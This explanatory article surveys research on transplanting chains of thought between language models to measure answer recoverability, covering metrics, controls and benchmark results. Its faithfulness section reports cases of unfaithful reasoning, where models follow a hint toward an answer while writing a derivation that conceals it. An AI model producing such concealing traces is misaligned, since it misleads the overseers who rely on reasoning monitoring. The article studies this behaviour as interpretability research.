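# Transplanting chains of thought to other models as a test of answer recoverability

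## What a transplant test does and what it measures

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from Pythagoras' theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Writing out the steps often raises a model's score on mathematics and other multi-step problems. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length before answering. Because the steps are in ordinary language, people also read them to find out how a model reached its conclusion.

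Researchers disagree about how much that reading is worth. One way to get evidence is a transplant, which means giving the text to a different model and checking whether it reaches the same answer. The text is called the *trace*, the model that wrote it is the *writer*, and the model that receives it is the *reader*. Some papers call the two models provider and receiver, or teacher and student. The test measures *answer recoverability*, the degree to which a reader can get the writer's answer from the trace.

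A match alone shows little, because the triangle trace ends with "30 cm", which the receiving model could copy, and most current models could do the sum without the trace. Much of the work in these experiments is distinguishing such cases.

### The procedure

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, and Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, follow much the same steps:

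1. The writer gets a question and produces a trace and an answer. The experimenter records the answer.
2. A program cuts out the trace. Reasoning models put their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, so the program can take exactly that stretch and leave the final reply behind.
3. The experimenter builds a prompt for the reader. It has the question in the reader's own chat format, then the reader's opening marker, then the writer's trace where the reader's own reasoning would have stood.
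4. The reader answers, and a program compares its answer with the writer's or with the correct one.

The prompt doesn't indicate that another model wrote the trace, so the reader continues a text in which the reasoning appears to be its own. This differs from weighing a hint in a user's message. To get a clean answer, Cheng and colleagues close the reasoning slot and add a cue, which for mathematics is "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:". They sample several answers and take the majority.

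Three design choices change what a match means.

In most experiments, the reader sees the question as well as the trace. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) hides the question, arguing that a model that sees it can always bypass the trace. The paper trains the writer to make the correct answer as probable as possible given the trace alone. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a variant that could still see the question. A writer without this training may leave needed numbers out of its trace, so a reader that can't see the question may fail only because it lacks those numbers. Hiding the question also doesn't stop the reader from copying an answer stated in the trace, such as "30 cm".

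The experimenter chooses whether the reader must answer at once. With a *forced answer*, the reader replies directly from the trace, so the result depends mostly on what the trace already contains. With *free continuation*, the experimenter leaves the reasoning slot open, and the reader may reason further before answering. It can then finish an incomplete derivation, but it can also ignore the trace and start again.

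Giving the reader a complete trace yields one number per question. Cheng and colleagues instead cut each trace into ten segments of similar length and give the reader the first segment, then the first two, and so on. This shows where the reader's answer changes, which they can compare with where the answer first appears in the trace. They treat these positions as approximate because cutting the trace differently would shift them.

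### Agreement, baseline and lift

Let there be $N$ questions. For question $i$, write $w_i$ for the writer's answer, $r_i$ for the reader's answer with the trace and $b_i$ for the reader's answer without it. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Agreement with the writer, $A$, and the no-trace baseline, $A_0$, are then

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[r_i=w_i],\qquad A_0=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[b_i=w_i].$$

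*Lift* is the difference, $A-A_0$. *Normalised lift* divides it by the room that the baseline left:

$$\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

*Accuracy* is defined the same way, with the correct answer in place of $w_i$, and an experimenter can also compute its baseline and lift. When the writer's answer is wrong, a reader that follows the trace gains agreement but may lose accuracy. Agreement is the natural measure of recoverability, though papers that study whether traces are useful tend to report accuracy.

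*Agreement among readers* is the share of questions on which two readers of the same trace give the same answer, averaged over all pairs of readers. It doesn't include the writer's answer, so it can be high while agreement with the writer is low, for instance if every reader corrects the same mistake in the trace. Pal and colleagues call a measure of this kind consistency.

The baseline without the trace can be set in two ways. Pal and colleagues leave the reasoning slot empty, so the reader must answer without reasoning. The alternative is to let the reader reason for itself. An empty slot is the right baseline for a forced answer, but it is too weak for free continuation, where part of the apparent lift would come from the reader's own reasoning. Baselines also differ a great deal between tasks. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the small model SmolLM3-3B, reasoning for itself, got 63%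 right on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro but only 10% on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, so agreement of 70% would mean very different things on the two tasks.

### An invented example

Suppose a writer and a reader face 200 questions. All the figures here are invented.

| What the reader gets | Matches with the writer | Agreement | Lift | Normalised lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 130 of 200 | 65% | – | – |
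| Full trace | 184 of 200 | 92% | 27 points | 77% |
| Trace with the stated answer removed | 160 of 200 | 80% | 15 points | 43% |

Without the trace, the reader's answer does not match the writer's on 70 questions. The full trace adds 54 matches (77% of 70), and the edited trace adds 30 (43%).

The reader's match rate is 92% with the trace and 65% without it, so supplying the text, including its stated answer, adds 27 points. Supplying only the writer's last sentence might have done as well. The 27 points are also a net gain: the reader may have gained 54 matches and lost none, or gained 64 and lost 10 because the trace led it to a different answer. Only a count of the changes in each direction would distinguish the two.

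Normalised lift makes readers with different baselines easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is high. If the reader had matched on 190 questions unaided, each further match would have moved the lift by 10 points. The questions a reader doesn't match on unaided are probably also harder than the rest, so achieving 77% of the possible improvement need not mean that the trace would lead the reader to a match on 77% of questions in general.

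The 15-point gain comes closest to what the test is meant to measure, because it shows how much the reasoning helps the reader once the conclusion is removed. With 200 questions, its 95% margin of error is about 5 points if the reader lost no matches, and about 7 if it gained 45 and lost 15. The 24 matches that disappeared after the edit may overcount or undercount copied answers, because the edit may have removed a necessary step along with the conclusion or left the answer in an earlier equation. None of the figures in the table measure whether the writer's answer was correct.

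### How a match can arise, and the control for each way

- **The text contains the answer.** The control is to remove it. Pal and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, delete every sentence that gives the answer and keep all the others word for word. The triangle shows why this is awkward. With the last sentence gone, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 30 cm" still stands, and with that gone too the reader has to do an addition. How much agreement rests on written answers is a matter for measurement, and it varies by task.
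- **The text contains reasoning that determines the answer.** This is the case of interest, and two controls help to confirm it. A trace from another question has the same length and manner but no relevant content, so any lift it produces must come from something else, such as the mere presence of a long passage before the answer. A paraphrase keeps the content and changes the wording. If agreement survives, the content probably carries the answer, rather than some pattern in the choice of words.
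- **The reader would have given the answer anyway.** The control is the no-trace baseline. It picks up the reader's prior, meaning the answers the reader leans towards before it sees any trace, as well as lucky guesses, which on a four-option test come to about one in four.
- **Writer and reader share a convention that an outsider would miss.** Imagine a trace with the line "apply the usual cutoff", and two models that both fill in 0.05 because they learned from the same kind of text. The control is a reader of different *lineage*, with another base model, other training data and other teacher models.

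A shared convention is hard to rule out because it passes the other controls. The reader fails without the trace and succeeds with it, the text doesn't state the answer, and a trace from another question does not help. A paraphrase exposes the convention only if the paraphrasing model disturbs it, and a close relative of the writer may well preserve it. Viteri and colleagues tried readers from other model families, including the old and weak GPT-2, to check that their traces held no private code. Pal and colleagues allow that different models may share a bias towards a particular explanation, so using a different model as the reader does not guarantee independence.

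Paraphrasing a whole chain of thought can preserve the answer stated in it, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their model almost always gave its answer in the last steps, so they paraphrased only the beginning, using a model that could not see the question. The original model then wrote the rest, and accuracy hardly changed.

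### Recoverability is not faithfulness

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the writer's answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the trace must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound by the standards of its field. They relax the last requirement because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. A trace need not record every internal computation to be faithful.

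A trace can give a reader enough to reach the answer and still be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4. A reader could easily get 4 from that derivation, but the result would not show that the hint had determined the answer before the model wrote the derivation.

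On easy questions, models often seem to settle on an answer early, even without a hint. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used simple linear classifiers to predict five small models' final yes-or-no answers from their internal activations just before they began to reason. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written steps helped accuracy most. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mainly need recall, the final answer could be decoded from the activations long before the trace revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer tended to emerge in the activations and the written reasoning together, more closely in DeepSeek-R1 than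 in GPT-OSS. A transplant on easy questions can therefore show high agreement even when the traces did little to help the writer reach its answer. The reader's baseline is also likely to be high on those questions, which is another reason to look at lift.

The opposite case is a faithful trace that is too short for other models to use. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 35 and 84. It recalls the 5-12-13 triple, multiplies by seven to get a third side of 91, and adds the sides to get 210. Its trace reads, "Familiar triple, times seven. Add up." That is an accurate summary, but a weak model that does not recall the triple will fail to recover the answer from it. A strong model will succeed, though it could have solved the problem without the trace. Recoverability therefore depends on which model reads the trace, which has no bearing on whether the trace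 is faithful to how its writer reached the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend such compressed traces, arguing that critics often mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They consider a trace detailed enough if an outside observer can reproduce the model's prediction from it, but add that such a trace can still omit the hint that swayed the model.

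*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) defines a related measure, *coverage*, as whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. It separates coverage from faithfulness because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to check faithfulness directly. A language model grades each trace from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 98% of the maximum on hard problems that it had solved, though some of its traces lacked most of the required calculations. A transplant tests whether another model can reach the answer from the trace, rather than relying on a grader's opinion that someone could.

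A transplant can still provide evidence about faithfulness when the same model writes and reads the trace, but under different conditions. *Thought Branches* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint towards a wrong option. It used 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and took one trace per question that followed the hint without mentioning it. The model then received growing portions of each trace, without the hint, and answered 100 times from each point. Any increase in the rate of the hinted answer must then come from the text of the trace.

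### Where the method comes from

The idea of subtracting a baseline is older than reasoning models. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, wanted to know whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. Their observer was itself a language model, T5-Base. For input $x_i$, output $\hat y_i$ and explanation $\hat e_i$, they took the observer's success with input and explanation and subtracted its success with the input alone. They also marked an explanation as leaking ($k_i=1$) if the observer could predict the output from the explanation without the input, and scored the two groups separately:

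$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\right),\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac12\left(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid\cdot]$ is 1 if the observer predicts the output from the information after the bar, and $n_k$ is the size of the group. Each $\text{LAS}_k$ is a lift. The correction mattered on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One model's explanations let the observer predict 93.7% of outputs but still scored −15.8 points, because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the observer.

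The leakage label is poorly suited to long traces. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on the other, yet the few that did not leak carry half the weight in the score. A complete derivation would also count as leaking, because a reader can follow it to the answer without seeing the question, which is the property Viteri and colleagues train for.

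Transplant tests also derive from tests by Lanham and colleagues, in which a 175-billion-parameter model read altered versions of its own traces. In one test, they cut the trace after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three sets of school science questions, the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time compared with no trace. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. The correct answer to one problem was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, so it was evidently using the text on that problem.

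When one model fills both roles, these tests measure how far it relies on its own trace. They do not show whether the trace would help a model with different training. Lanham and colleagues had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they do not claim that a trace that passes every test is faithful.

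## Five reasoning models given one trace with the answer removed

Pal and colleagues gave the same trace to five reasoning models and compared their answers to find out whether a trace helps models other than the one that produced it. They were mainly interested in traces as explanations. If scientists are to learn anything from a model's reasoning, it should capture a pattern in the problem that others can pick up, and not only the quirks of that model.

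### Models, tasks and conditions

The five models were Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B (Nemotron-1.5B from here on), OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

The main task came from *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,047 test items built around 55 calculators that doctors use. To work out a clinical value, a model has to recall the right formula or scoring rule, find the relevant values in a patient note that averages more than 500 words, and do the arithmetic.

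An invented patient has a calcium level of 8.2 mg/dL and an albumin level of 2.5 g/dL. Doctors correct calcium for low albumin by adding 0.8 mg/dL for each g/dL of albumin below 4. A trace might contain the line "8.2 + 0.8 × (4.0 − 2.5) = 9.4" and end with the sentence "The corrected calcium is 9.4 mg/dL."

Pal and colleagues drew 100 of these items at random. They also used 100 examples of Instruction Induction, five from each of 20 tasks. In each example, a model sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and must write the instruction that connects them. Eight tasks came from the original benchmark, and the researchers wrote the other 12, including one that asks for the number of consonants in the word with the most vowels.

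Each model answered under four conditions:

- The reasoning slot was empty.
- The slot held the model's own trace. The model wrote one version by always taking the most probable next token (a word or part of one) and another by sampling.
- The slot held a different model's trace.
- The slot held an ensembled trace, which several models had composed together.

In the main results, o4-mini first deleted any sentences that stated the answer.

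To make an ensembled trace, two models act as generators and a third as evaluator. Each generator proposes three continuations of at most 15 tokens. The evaluator calculates how probable each one is and adds the most probable to the trace. The generators then continue from the extended trace until one of them ends its reasoning or the trace reaches a maximum length. The aim is to filter out wording and steps peculiar to one model.

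### Agreement, including agreement on wrong answers

The headline measure is agreement among readers. On MedCalc-Bench, it rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when the models shared a trace.

Two different models given the same trace were more likely to agree than one model answering twice with different traces. When Pal and colleagues compared each model's most-probable-token answers with its sampled answers on MedCalc-Bench, the two matched on between 20% and about 50% of questions.

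On Instruction Induction, agreement rose from 54% to 62% with ensembled traces. Two models rarely write an instruction in identical words, so the researchers measured agreement by average BERTScore, which compares the numerical representations a language model assigns to the words in each text. A shared trace can raise this score by supplying shared phrasing, so the 8-point gain is weak evidence that the models found the same rule more often.

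The larger rise on MedCalc-Bench includes a good deal of agreement on wrong answers. Pal and colleagues plot the split between correct and wrong agreement for each condition, and their accuracy figures also give a minimum for agreement on wrong answers. Two readers can't both be right on more questions than the less accurate one gets right, so agreement on correct answers, averaged over all pairs, can't exceed the readers' average accuracy. That average was at most 0.42 in every condition, so at least 24 of the 66 points were agreement on answers that the researchers scored as wrong.

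If all five readers give the same wrong decimal, that is stronger evidence that they used the trace than if they agree on a correct answer, which each of them may have known already. But models can also share a mistake without sharing a trace. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found that models may recall a different version of a formula from the one the benchmark expects. Two models that recalled the same version would give the same "wrong" answer.

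Agreement among the readers is also a poor guide to whether a trace is correct, because they often agree on a wrong answer. Agreement rose by 41 points, while average accuracy rose from 0.29 with an empty slot to about 0.40 with the best traces.

One complication is that some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor over the original test set, and at least four of the five marked 279 of the 1,047 items (26.6%) as suspicious. Some of the shared "wrong" answers may therefore be right. Pal and colleagues repeated their analysis on items that also appear in a corrected edition of the benchmark, and the agreement trends held. But agreement among readers doesn't depend on the labels, so that check doesn't show how much of the agreement was on answers that were actually wrong.

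The second is rounding. Khandekar and colleagues accept an answer within 5% of the label for laboratory, physical and dosage calculations, which make up 58% of the test set. Pal and colleagues required an exact match, so two models count as disagreeing when they round an intermediate value differently. That disagreement disappears when both take the rounded value from a shared trace, which may explain some of the 41-point rise. Some answers that Pal and colleagues scored as wrong would also have passed under the benchmark's own rule.

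### Strong and weak writers

Accuracy shows whether a trace moved the models toward or away from the correct answer. The table gives the share of the 100 MedCalc-Bench questions that each model got right when given traces from which o4-mini had removed the stated answers.

| Source of the trace | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (empty slot) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
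| Nemotron-1.5B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Ensemble of QwQ and DAPO, with GPT-OSS as evaluator | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.43 with its own trace and 0.24 with Nemotron-1.5B's. Nemotron-1.5B improved from 0.14 with its own trace to 0.26 with GPT-OSS-20B's. OpenThinker-7B's traces had the most uniform effect. With them, all five models scored between 0.21 and 0.26, close to OpenThinker-7B's own 0.24, although three of the models scored at least 0.36 with no trace.

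With 100 questions, an accuracy near 0.4 has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-OSS-20B's fall of 19 points is hard to attribute to chance. Nemotron-1.5B's rise of 12 points could more easily be chance, and gaps of two or three points between the stronger writers are too small to show which of them writes better traces. Pal and colleagues checked that the models ranked in the same order on their sample as on the full benchmark, but only with an empty slot and with the models' own traces.

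The scores in the first row are surprisingly high. An empty reasoning slot did not lower GPT-OSS-20B's score, and across the five models, a model's own trace added only about 3 points on average, possibly because a model can still work through the problem in its reply after the slot closes. If the readers did that, the baseline includes some reasoning, and the comparison shows how a trace affects a model that can also reason in its reply. That would make the low scores with OpenThinker-7B's traces more striking, since the stronger readers could have corrected the traces in their replies but mostly did not.

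Ensembling helped agreement more than accuracy. Ensembles with GPT-OSS-20B as the evaluator had the highest agreement, but the best of these averaged 0.40 in accuracy, compared with 0.39 for GPT-OSS-20B's traces alone. The method selects text to which another model assigns high probability, without checking whether each step is correct.

The comparison also favours ensembles because the models that produce a trace are among its readers, and Pal and colleagues found higher agreement in pairs that include the source of the trace. Five readers form ten pairs. Four of these include the writer when a single model writes the trace, while nine include a model that helped to write or select the text when two generators and an evaluator produce it. Some of the ensembles' advantage may come from this overlap.

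### Training a writer on the final answer

Reinforcement learning can change how well a writer's traces work for other models, even when the reward doesn't depend on those models. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They took their settings from *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the reward depends on the final answer. They then gave the same five readers traces from before and after training.

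| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' average accuracy | Agreement among readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.46 |

The DeepSeek model's traces more than tripled the readers' agreement without making the readers more accurate, but agreement started oddly low. With the untrained model's traces, the readers agreed on only 11% of questions, less than half the 25% baseline, even though their average accuracy of 0.30 was about the same as with an empty slot. The untrained traces seem to have made the readers' answers vary more without lowering their average score.

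After training, at least 10 of the 39 percentage points of agreement must have been on wrong answers, because agreement on correct answers can't exceed the readers' accuracy of 29%. The other 29 points could come from the readers now getting the same questions right, where before they got different ones right. The averages show that the readers' agreement can rise a lot with no gain in accuracy, but they don't establish that training taught the writer to spread errors more consistently.

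Training Llama raised its readers' accuracy to 0.44 and their agreement to 0.46, so nearly all of their agreement could have been on correct answers. Llama's own accuracy rose to 0.45. It probably learned the benchmark's formulas during training and wrote them into its traces, where the readers could use them. Only one model showed each pattern, so the experiment can't show whether the writer's own improvement explains the difference.

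### What people thought of the traces

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to judge traces for MedCalc-Bench problems. Each participant saw five examples from a pool of ten problems. The traces came from GPT-OSS-20B, DAPO-Qwen-32B and two ensembles. Participants scored each trace from 1 to 5 on how clear its steps were, how easy it was to follow and how confident they felt that they had understood it. They also ranked the traces from most to least understandable.

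Pal and colleagues found that agreement among the model readers predicted these ratings better than accuracy did. Participants rated GPT-OSS-20B's traces lowest, with a clarity score 1.58 points below that of the better-liked ensemble. Yet the model readers were about as accurate with those traces as with DAPO-Qwen-32B's, averaging 0.39 and 0.38.

The researchers advise caution because the correlation rests on only four kinds of trace. Differences between the four, such as length or style, could produce the same trend. Participants also judged the traces without using them to solve anything, because many lacked the medical knowledge. A high rating means that participants found a trace understandable, which is weaker evidence than if they had used it to reach the right value.

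The statistical results also depend on the analysis. In one analysis, the better-liked ensemble beat DAPO-Qwen-32B on all three scores with high significance. But that analysis counts 375 pairs of ratings for each comparison, or 25 per participant, and ratings by the same person are unlikely to be independent. A separate set of tests in the same paper found no significant difference on any of the three scores.

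### What remains after the answer is removed

Removing the stated answer is as awkward here as in the triangle example, because one line can be both a reasoning step and a statement of the result. If o4-mini keeps the calcium calculation, a model given the trace can copy 9.4. Deleting the line may also remove the formula, because Pal and colleagues didn't allow o4-mini to rewrite sentences.

How often each of these happened is unknown. Pal and colleagues report no check of the edits against human judgement. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a leak detector validated against 205 hand-labelled candidate sentences. Cheng and colleagues leave the trace intact and locate the segment where the answer first appears.

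The accuracy scores before and after removal provide some indirect evidence. With traces from the three stronger writers, the readers' average accuracy fell from 0.41 to between 0.37 and 0.39. The four larger readers' accuracy changed by at most 6 points, and sometimes rose. Nemotron-1.5B's accuracy fell more, from 0.39 to 0.26 with GPT-OSS-20B's traces and by 7 points with each of the two 32B models' traces.

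The smallest reader therefore seems to have relied partly on the stated answer, and the edit probably hid that answer in a fair number of traces. The larger readers may have completed the last calculation themselves or found the result in an equation that o4-mini had left in place. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart would require searching the edited traces for the final number.

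Even a perfect edit would leave a lot of help in the text. A trace that gives the formula and the patient's values supplies two of the three things MedCalc-Bench requires, leaving only the arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe measured how much the formula helps by adding the calculator's specification to the prompt, which raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy on 1,100 items from 51.9% to 81.5%. Further guidance on extracting the values and carrying out the steps added only half a percentage point.

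A transplanted trace on this benchmark may thus help mainly by supplying formulas. That still counts as answer recoverability, but it is weak evidence that the receiving model can follow a long argument, and the result may not carry over to tasks where the inference is the hard part. Instruction Induction is closer to such a task, and the gains there were small.

### Four relatives and one outsider

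Four of the five models descend from Qwen, Alibaba's model family; the exception is GPT-OSS-20B. Nemotron-1.5B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B have Qwen in their names or repository labels. OpenThinker-7B's model card gives its base as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on data distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Six of the ten pairs of readers therefore consist of two Qwen descendants, and those pairs have most of the weight in the 66% average.

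Traces also helped when they came from a different model family. OpenThinker-7B rose from 0.18 with an empty slot to 0.44 with GPT-OSS-20B's traces, a larger gain than it got from any Qwen relative's traces. Traces from the trained Llama model, also outside the Qwen family, brought the models given them to an average of 0.44. Shared Qwen weights can't explain either result. They could still have raised the headline agreement figure, because two related models may fill a gap in a trace in the same way. Pal and colleagues don't report agreement separately for related and unrelated pairs.

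The researchers hope that agreement between models could eventually stand in for human understanding, and their caveat about a shared bias towards an explanation applies to that step from models to people. Four of the five models tested were from one family, so the experiment had little chance of detecting such a bias.

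## How much of the result comes from answers already written in the trace

Pal and colleagues deleted stated answers from their traces. Cheng and colleagues left the answers in and gave the reader each trace a tenth at a time. They then compared the point where the correct answer first appeared in the trace with the point where the reader first answered correctly. A reader that only copies can't answer correctly before the answer appears, except by luck.

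### Three writers and four weaker readers

Three models wrote traces and four weaker ones read them, which makes 12 pairs. Roles depended on scores, not size, so one reader has 8 billion parameters while one writer has 4 billion. The table gives each model's accuracy when it answers with its own full reasoning.

| Role | Model | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 84% | 81% | 96% |
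| Writer | Qwen3-4B | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Writer | GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Reader | Qwen3-1.7B | 46% | 63% | 62% |
| Reader | SmolLM3-3B | 40% | 63% | 10% |
| Reader | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37% | 62% | 25% |
| Reader | Qwen3-0.6B | 16% | 41% | 8% |

Cheng and colleagues chose the three benchmarks because answers emerge differently in each:

- AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and it usually comes at the end of a long derivation. The experiment used the 90 problems from 2024 to 2026.
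- MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question and depends heavily on knowledge. Traces tend to compare the options, and a reader may know the answer before it sees any of this.
- ZebraLogic asks which person, pet, drink and so on belongs to which house. The answer is a complete grid, which a trace fills in cell by cell, and a reader scores only if every cell is right.

Each writer produced one trace per problem, and every reader saw that same trace. The researchers divided each trace into ten segments, cutting between sentences where possible and keeping the segments as close to equal in length as the sentences allowed. At each cut, they tested the reader with both a forced answer and free continuation.

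### Why success with the full trace says little

With complete traces, the readers were nearly as accurate as the writers. The average gap over all 12 pairs and both conditions was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Some of the ZebraLogic gap seems to come from readers breaking the required answer format.

These are big gains for models that solve 16% to 46% of AIME problems on their own, but a short script that copied the final answer from each trace would also have a gap close to zero.

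On average, the reader models scored no higher than the writer models. They would have scored higher if they had checked the reasoning and corrected the writers' mistakes, unless new errors cancelled out the corrections.

### Locating the answer

Cheng and colleagues define *answer leakage* as the first segment of the trace in which the correct final answer appears explicitly. They detect it differently on each benchmark.

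For AIME, a program searches the trace for the correct integer as a standalone number. This wouldn't work for an option letter or a grid, so on the other two benchmarks a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the ten segments and picks the earliest one that gives the complete answer in one continuous statement. It is instructed not to solve the problem or give credit for hints or partial narrowing. If a segment boundary splits the statement, the later segment counts. The researchers checked 50 examples from each of the two benchmarks by hand and agreed with the model on all of them.

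ZebraLogic has a second measure because a trace can reveal most of a grid long before it states the whole grid. The same model lists the cells that each segment first states explicitly. A cell counts only if the text names the house, the attribute and the value.

The main statistic uses cases in which the writer answered correctly and the reader did so at at least one cut. It measures whether the reader first answered correctly before leakage, or at or after it. It excludes traces with wrong answers, which are left for other experiments, because the correct answer may never appear in them.

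### Forced answers

On AIME, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after leakage, the point where the answer first appears in the trace. When all four readers received traces from Qwen3-4B, their accuracy curves nearly overlapped from the first segment to the last, even though one reader solves nearly three times as many problems alone as another. Their accuracy rose in step with the share of traces that had already given the answer. This is the pattern copying would produce, since even a weak model can copy a number.

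The result partly follows from the task. A model that must answer immediately can't work through the rest of a competition problem, so even a good partial derivation is of little use to it. The 94.5% therefore shows that a forced answer on AIME mostly measures whether the answer is already in the text. The earlier text could still help a model that had time to reason.

On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before leakage. The readers' curves were already separated before any of the trace was provided, and they kept roughly the same order until near the end. Much of the early success therefore comes from the readers' prior knowledge, though two other factors probably contribute.

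The leakage measure is designed not to count narrowing, in which a trace rules out some of the options. A trace that has ruled out eight of ten options helps the model reading it a great deal, so an answer given "before leakage" may still have relied on the trace.

Luck also pushes the 64.4% up, because the statistic counts the first correct answer even if the reader changes it at the next cut. Suppose the seventh segment states the answer to a ten-option question. A reader that made a new random guess at each of the six earlier cuts would be right at least once 47% of the time ($1-0.9^6$). Real readers don't guess afresh each time, so the true effect is smaller. On AIME, with a thousand possible answers, the same calculation gives 0.6%.

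ZebraLogic falls in between. Readers gave their first correct answer before the complete grid appeared in 40.1% of cases. But on average, 82.8% of the correct cells were already explicit when a reader first got the whole grid right, which suggests that the readers, which had to answer at once, did little reasoning of their own.

Filling in the missing cells may take very little reasoning. If a puzzle has five houses and the trace has placed four of the five pets, the fifth pet goes in the remaining house. A trace that does this for every attribute states 80% of the grid, and the reader can fill in the rest without any clues from the puzzle.

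That average may cover all first correct answers, including the 59.9% that came once the full grid was in the text. The share of explicit cells for those should be 100%, so the other 40.1% would average only about 57%, which leaves more for the reader to fill in. Cheng and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. Either way, checking only whether the complete answer has appeared misses much of what a reader can take from a partly filled grid.

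### Free continuation

When readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers on AIME came before leakage, compared with 5.5% under forced answers. This was the only difference between the two conditions, which used the same traces and readers.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with one AIME problem, where the trace first states the correct answer in its seventh segment. Readers forced to answer immediately are all wrong before that segment, and several become correct together once it is included. Under free continuation, several readers are correct before the seventh segment, starting at different cuts. The difference fits the two explanations, because readers that copy the answer should all change when it appears, while readers that finish the derivation themselves should need different amounts of the trace.

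On ZebraLogic, 77.1% of first correct answers under free continuation came before the trace contained the complete grid. On average, 37.7% of cells were explicit, less than half the share for forced answers, so the readers filled in much more of the grid themselves.

The 88.1% overstates what the traces contributed because it includes problems the reader could have solved alone. Cheng and colleagues excluded these by counting only the AIME cases in which a reader failed with no trace but succeeded with a prefix that didn't yet contain the answer. There were 494 such cases out of a possible 1,080 (12 pairs × 90 problems), or about 46%.

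DeepSeek-V4-Flash then labelled the 494 prefixes by the kind of help they offered, classing 235 as mainly supplying an approach, 234 as supplying derivation steps, and 25 as mixed or unclear.

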